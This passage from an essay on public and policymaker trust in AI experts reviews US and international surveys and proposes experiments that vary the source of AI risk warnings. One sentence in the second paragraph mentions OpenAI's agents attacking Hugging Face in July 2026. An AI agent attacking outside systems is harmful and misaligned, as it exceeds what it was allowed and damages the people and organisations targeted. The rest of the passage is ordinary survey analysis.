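Republicans and Democrats differ more in their trust in technology companies than in their trust in independent experts. Fathom found that 56% of Republicans trusted experts to ensure guardrails and 55% trusted companies. Among Democrats, the figures were 59% and 50%. President Trump's choice of executives for most seats on his science council is therefore less at odds with his own voters than Anthropic's national figures suggest. Yet most Republicans also think AI is regulated too little. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March 2026, found that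 53% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

All these surveys of trust in experts took place before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Trust in AI researchers may have risen since then because some had warned of such behaviour, or fallen because others had built the agents.

### Surveys outside the United States

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The professional services firm KPMG helped pay for the study, which researchers at the University of Melbourne carried out independently. The researchers asked who should regulate AI, and respondents could support several answers.

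In the full report, published with KPMG (2025), 76% supported international law, 69% regulation by government or existing regulators, and 65% regulation by the industry itself. A dedicated, independent AI regulator had the least support, at 64%. This may not conflict with Americans' preference for independent experts, because the questions differ. A regulator has legal powers that an adviser lacks, and people may see no need for a new agency when existing ones could do the work. They may also know little about what existing agencies do, since 83% were unaware of any law or policy on AI in their own country.

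*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), another international survey, by the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, found that across 25 countries more people trusted their own country or the EU to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. This is a problem for international advice on AI, because most frontier developers are American. Neither finding is about trust in professors, but both suggest that an adviser's nationality, or the government behind an assessment, could affect how people receive the advice.

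### Whose advice policymakers use

Evidence about policymakers is much more limited. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys from 2022 and 2023. The officials were both optimistic and pessimistic about AI, and their approval of it varied widely by use. However, local officials do not write the rules for frontier models, and their opinions do not show whose advice shaped those views.

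The public record provides only indirect evidence of which experts policymakers trust. The House of Lords committee drew more on Russell's proposals for regulation than on his forecasts. Nancy Pelosi cited Fei-Fei Li's standing when she opposed California's SB 1047, but the citation doesn't show whether Li persuaded her or whether Pelosi already opposed the bill and found a respected scientist who agreed.

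Records also overrepresent advice that politicians were willing to acknowledge. They seldom include a private call from a company, or show that an official read a scientist's advice and ignored it. Researchers could learn more by interviewing legislators and their staff about particular decisions. They could ask whom the staff contacted, what each person recommended and what changed afterwards, then compare the answers with successive drafts of the bill. Asking legislators whether they value professors in general would be less informative, since few would say no.

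### Whether the messenger makes a difference

Surveys can show that people say they trust professors, but testing whether people believe a warning because a professor gives it requires an experiment that varies the warning's source. Such experiments are hard to find for warnings about AI.

Some studies come close to measuring how much the speaker affects people's views on AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that the Harvard audience's median risk estimate was 20 percentage points higher after the event than before. The change was smaller among people who already knew more about the subject. But everyone heard the same speakers, so the study cannot separate the effect of who spoke from that of what they said. The University of Zurich's experiments on existential risk tested the content of messages instead of their source.

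Research on other subjects suggests ways to study public trust in academics who speak about AI risk. *Public perception of scientists* describes an experiment that varied scientists' social background, political party and professional characteristics to see which ones affect public opinion of them. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues* found that the way scientists talk about risk can change how credible people think they are and which political side people place them on. If the same is true of AI, a professor who warns about its risks might lose the reputation for neutrality that made the warning persuasive.

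A decisive experiment would give everyone the same short text about AI and randomly change a few facts about its author:

- the employer, which could be a university, an AI developer, a non-profit or a government testing body
- the source of research funding, such as a company, a donor who fears catastrophe or a public agency
- the message, which would either warn of a danger or say that people exaggerate it
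- the request, which would either ask for a particular law or leave policy out

Experiments on trust in AI experts need to vary the message because a speaker's apparent motives can make a claim more or less credible. People might trust a professor more than a company scientist when both say AI is safe, but trust the company scientist more when both say it is dangerous, since the company has more to lose. An experiment with only warnings would not detect this reversal.

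The researchers would then ask separately whether the author seems honest, whether the author seems competent, whether the claim is true, and whether people like the author should make the decisions. Disclosing a company grant might lower ratings of the author's honesty but leave belief in the claim unchanged. In that case, disclosure rules would give readers useful information without making scientists' advice less effective.

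An experiment comparing trust in university and company scientists needs a large sample. Suppose about half of readers believe a warning from a university scientist. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference when a company scientist gives the same warning, using the usual test for statistical significance, researchers need about 3,200 people, half for each employer. To test whether the gap between the two employers changes by five points when the message is reassuring, they need about four times that total. Anthropic's survey of nearly 52,000 people was large enough for either test.

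Congress has only 535 voting members, so an experiment on legislators would need a different design. Researchers could present each legislator or staff member with several pairs of fictional experts and ask which expert in each pair they would invite to testify. This would show what they look for in an adviser, but not whether they would follow the advice.
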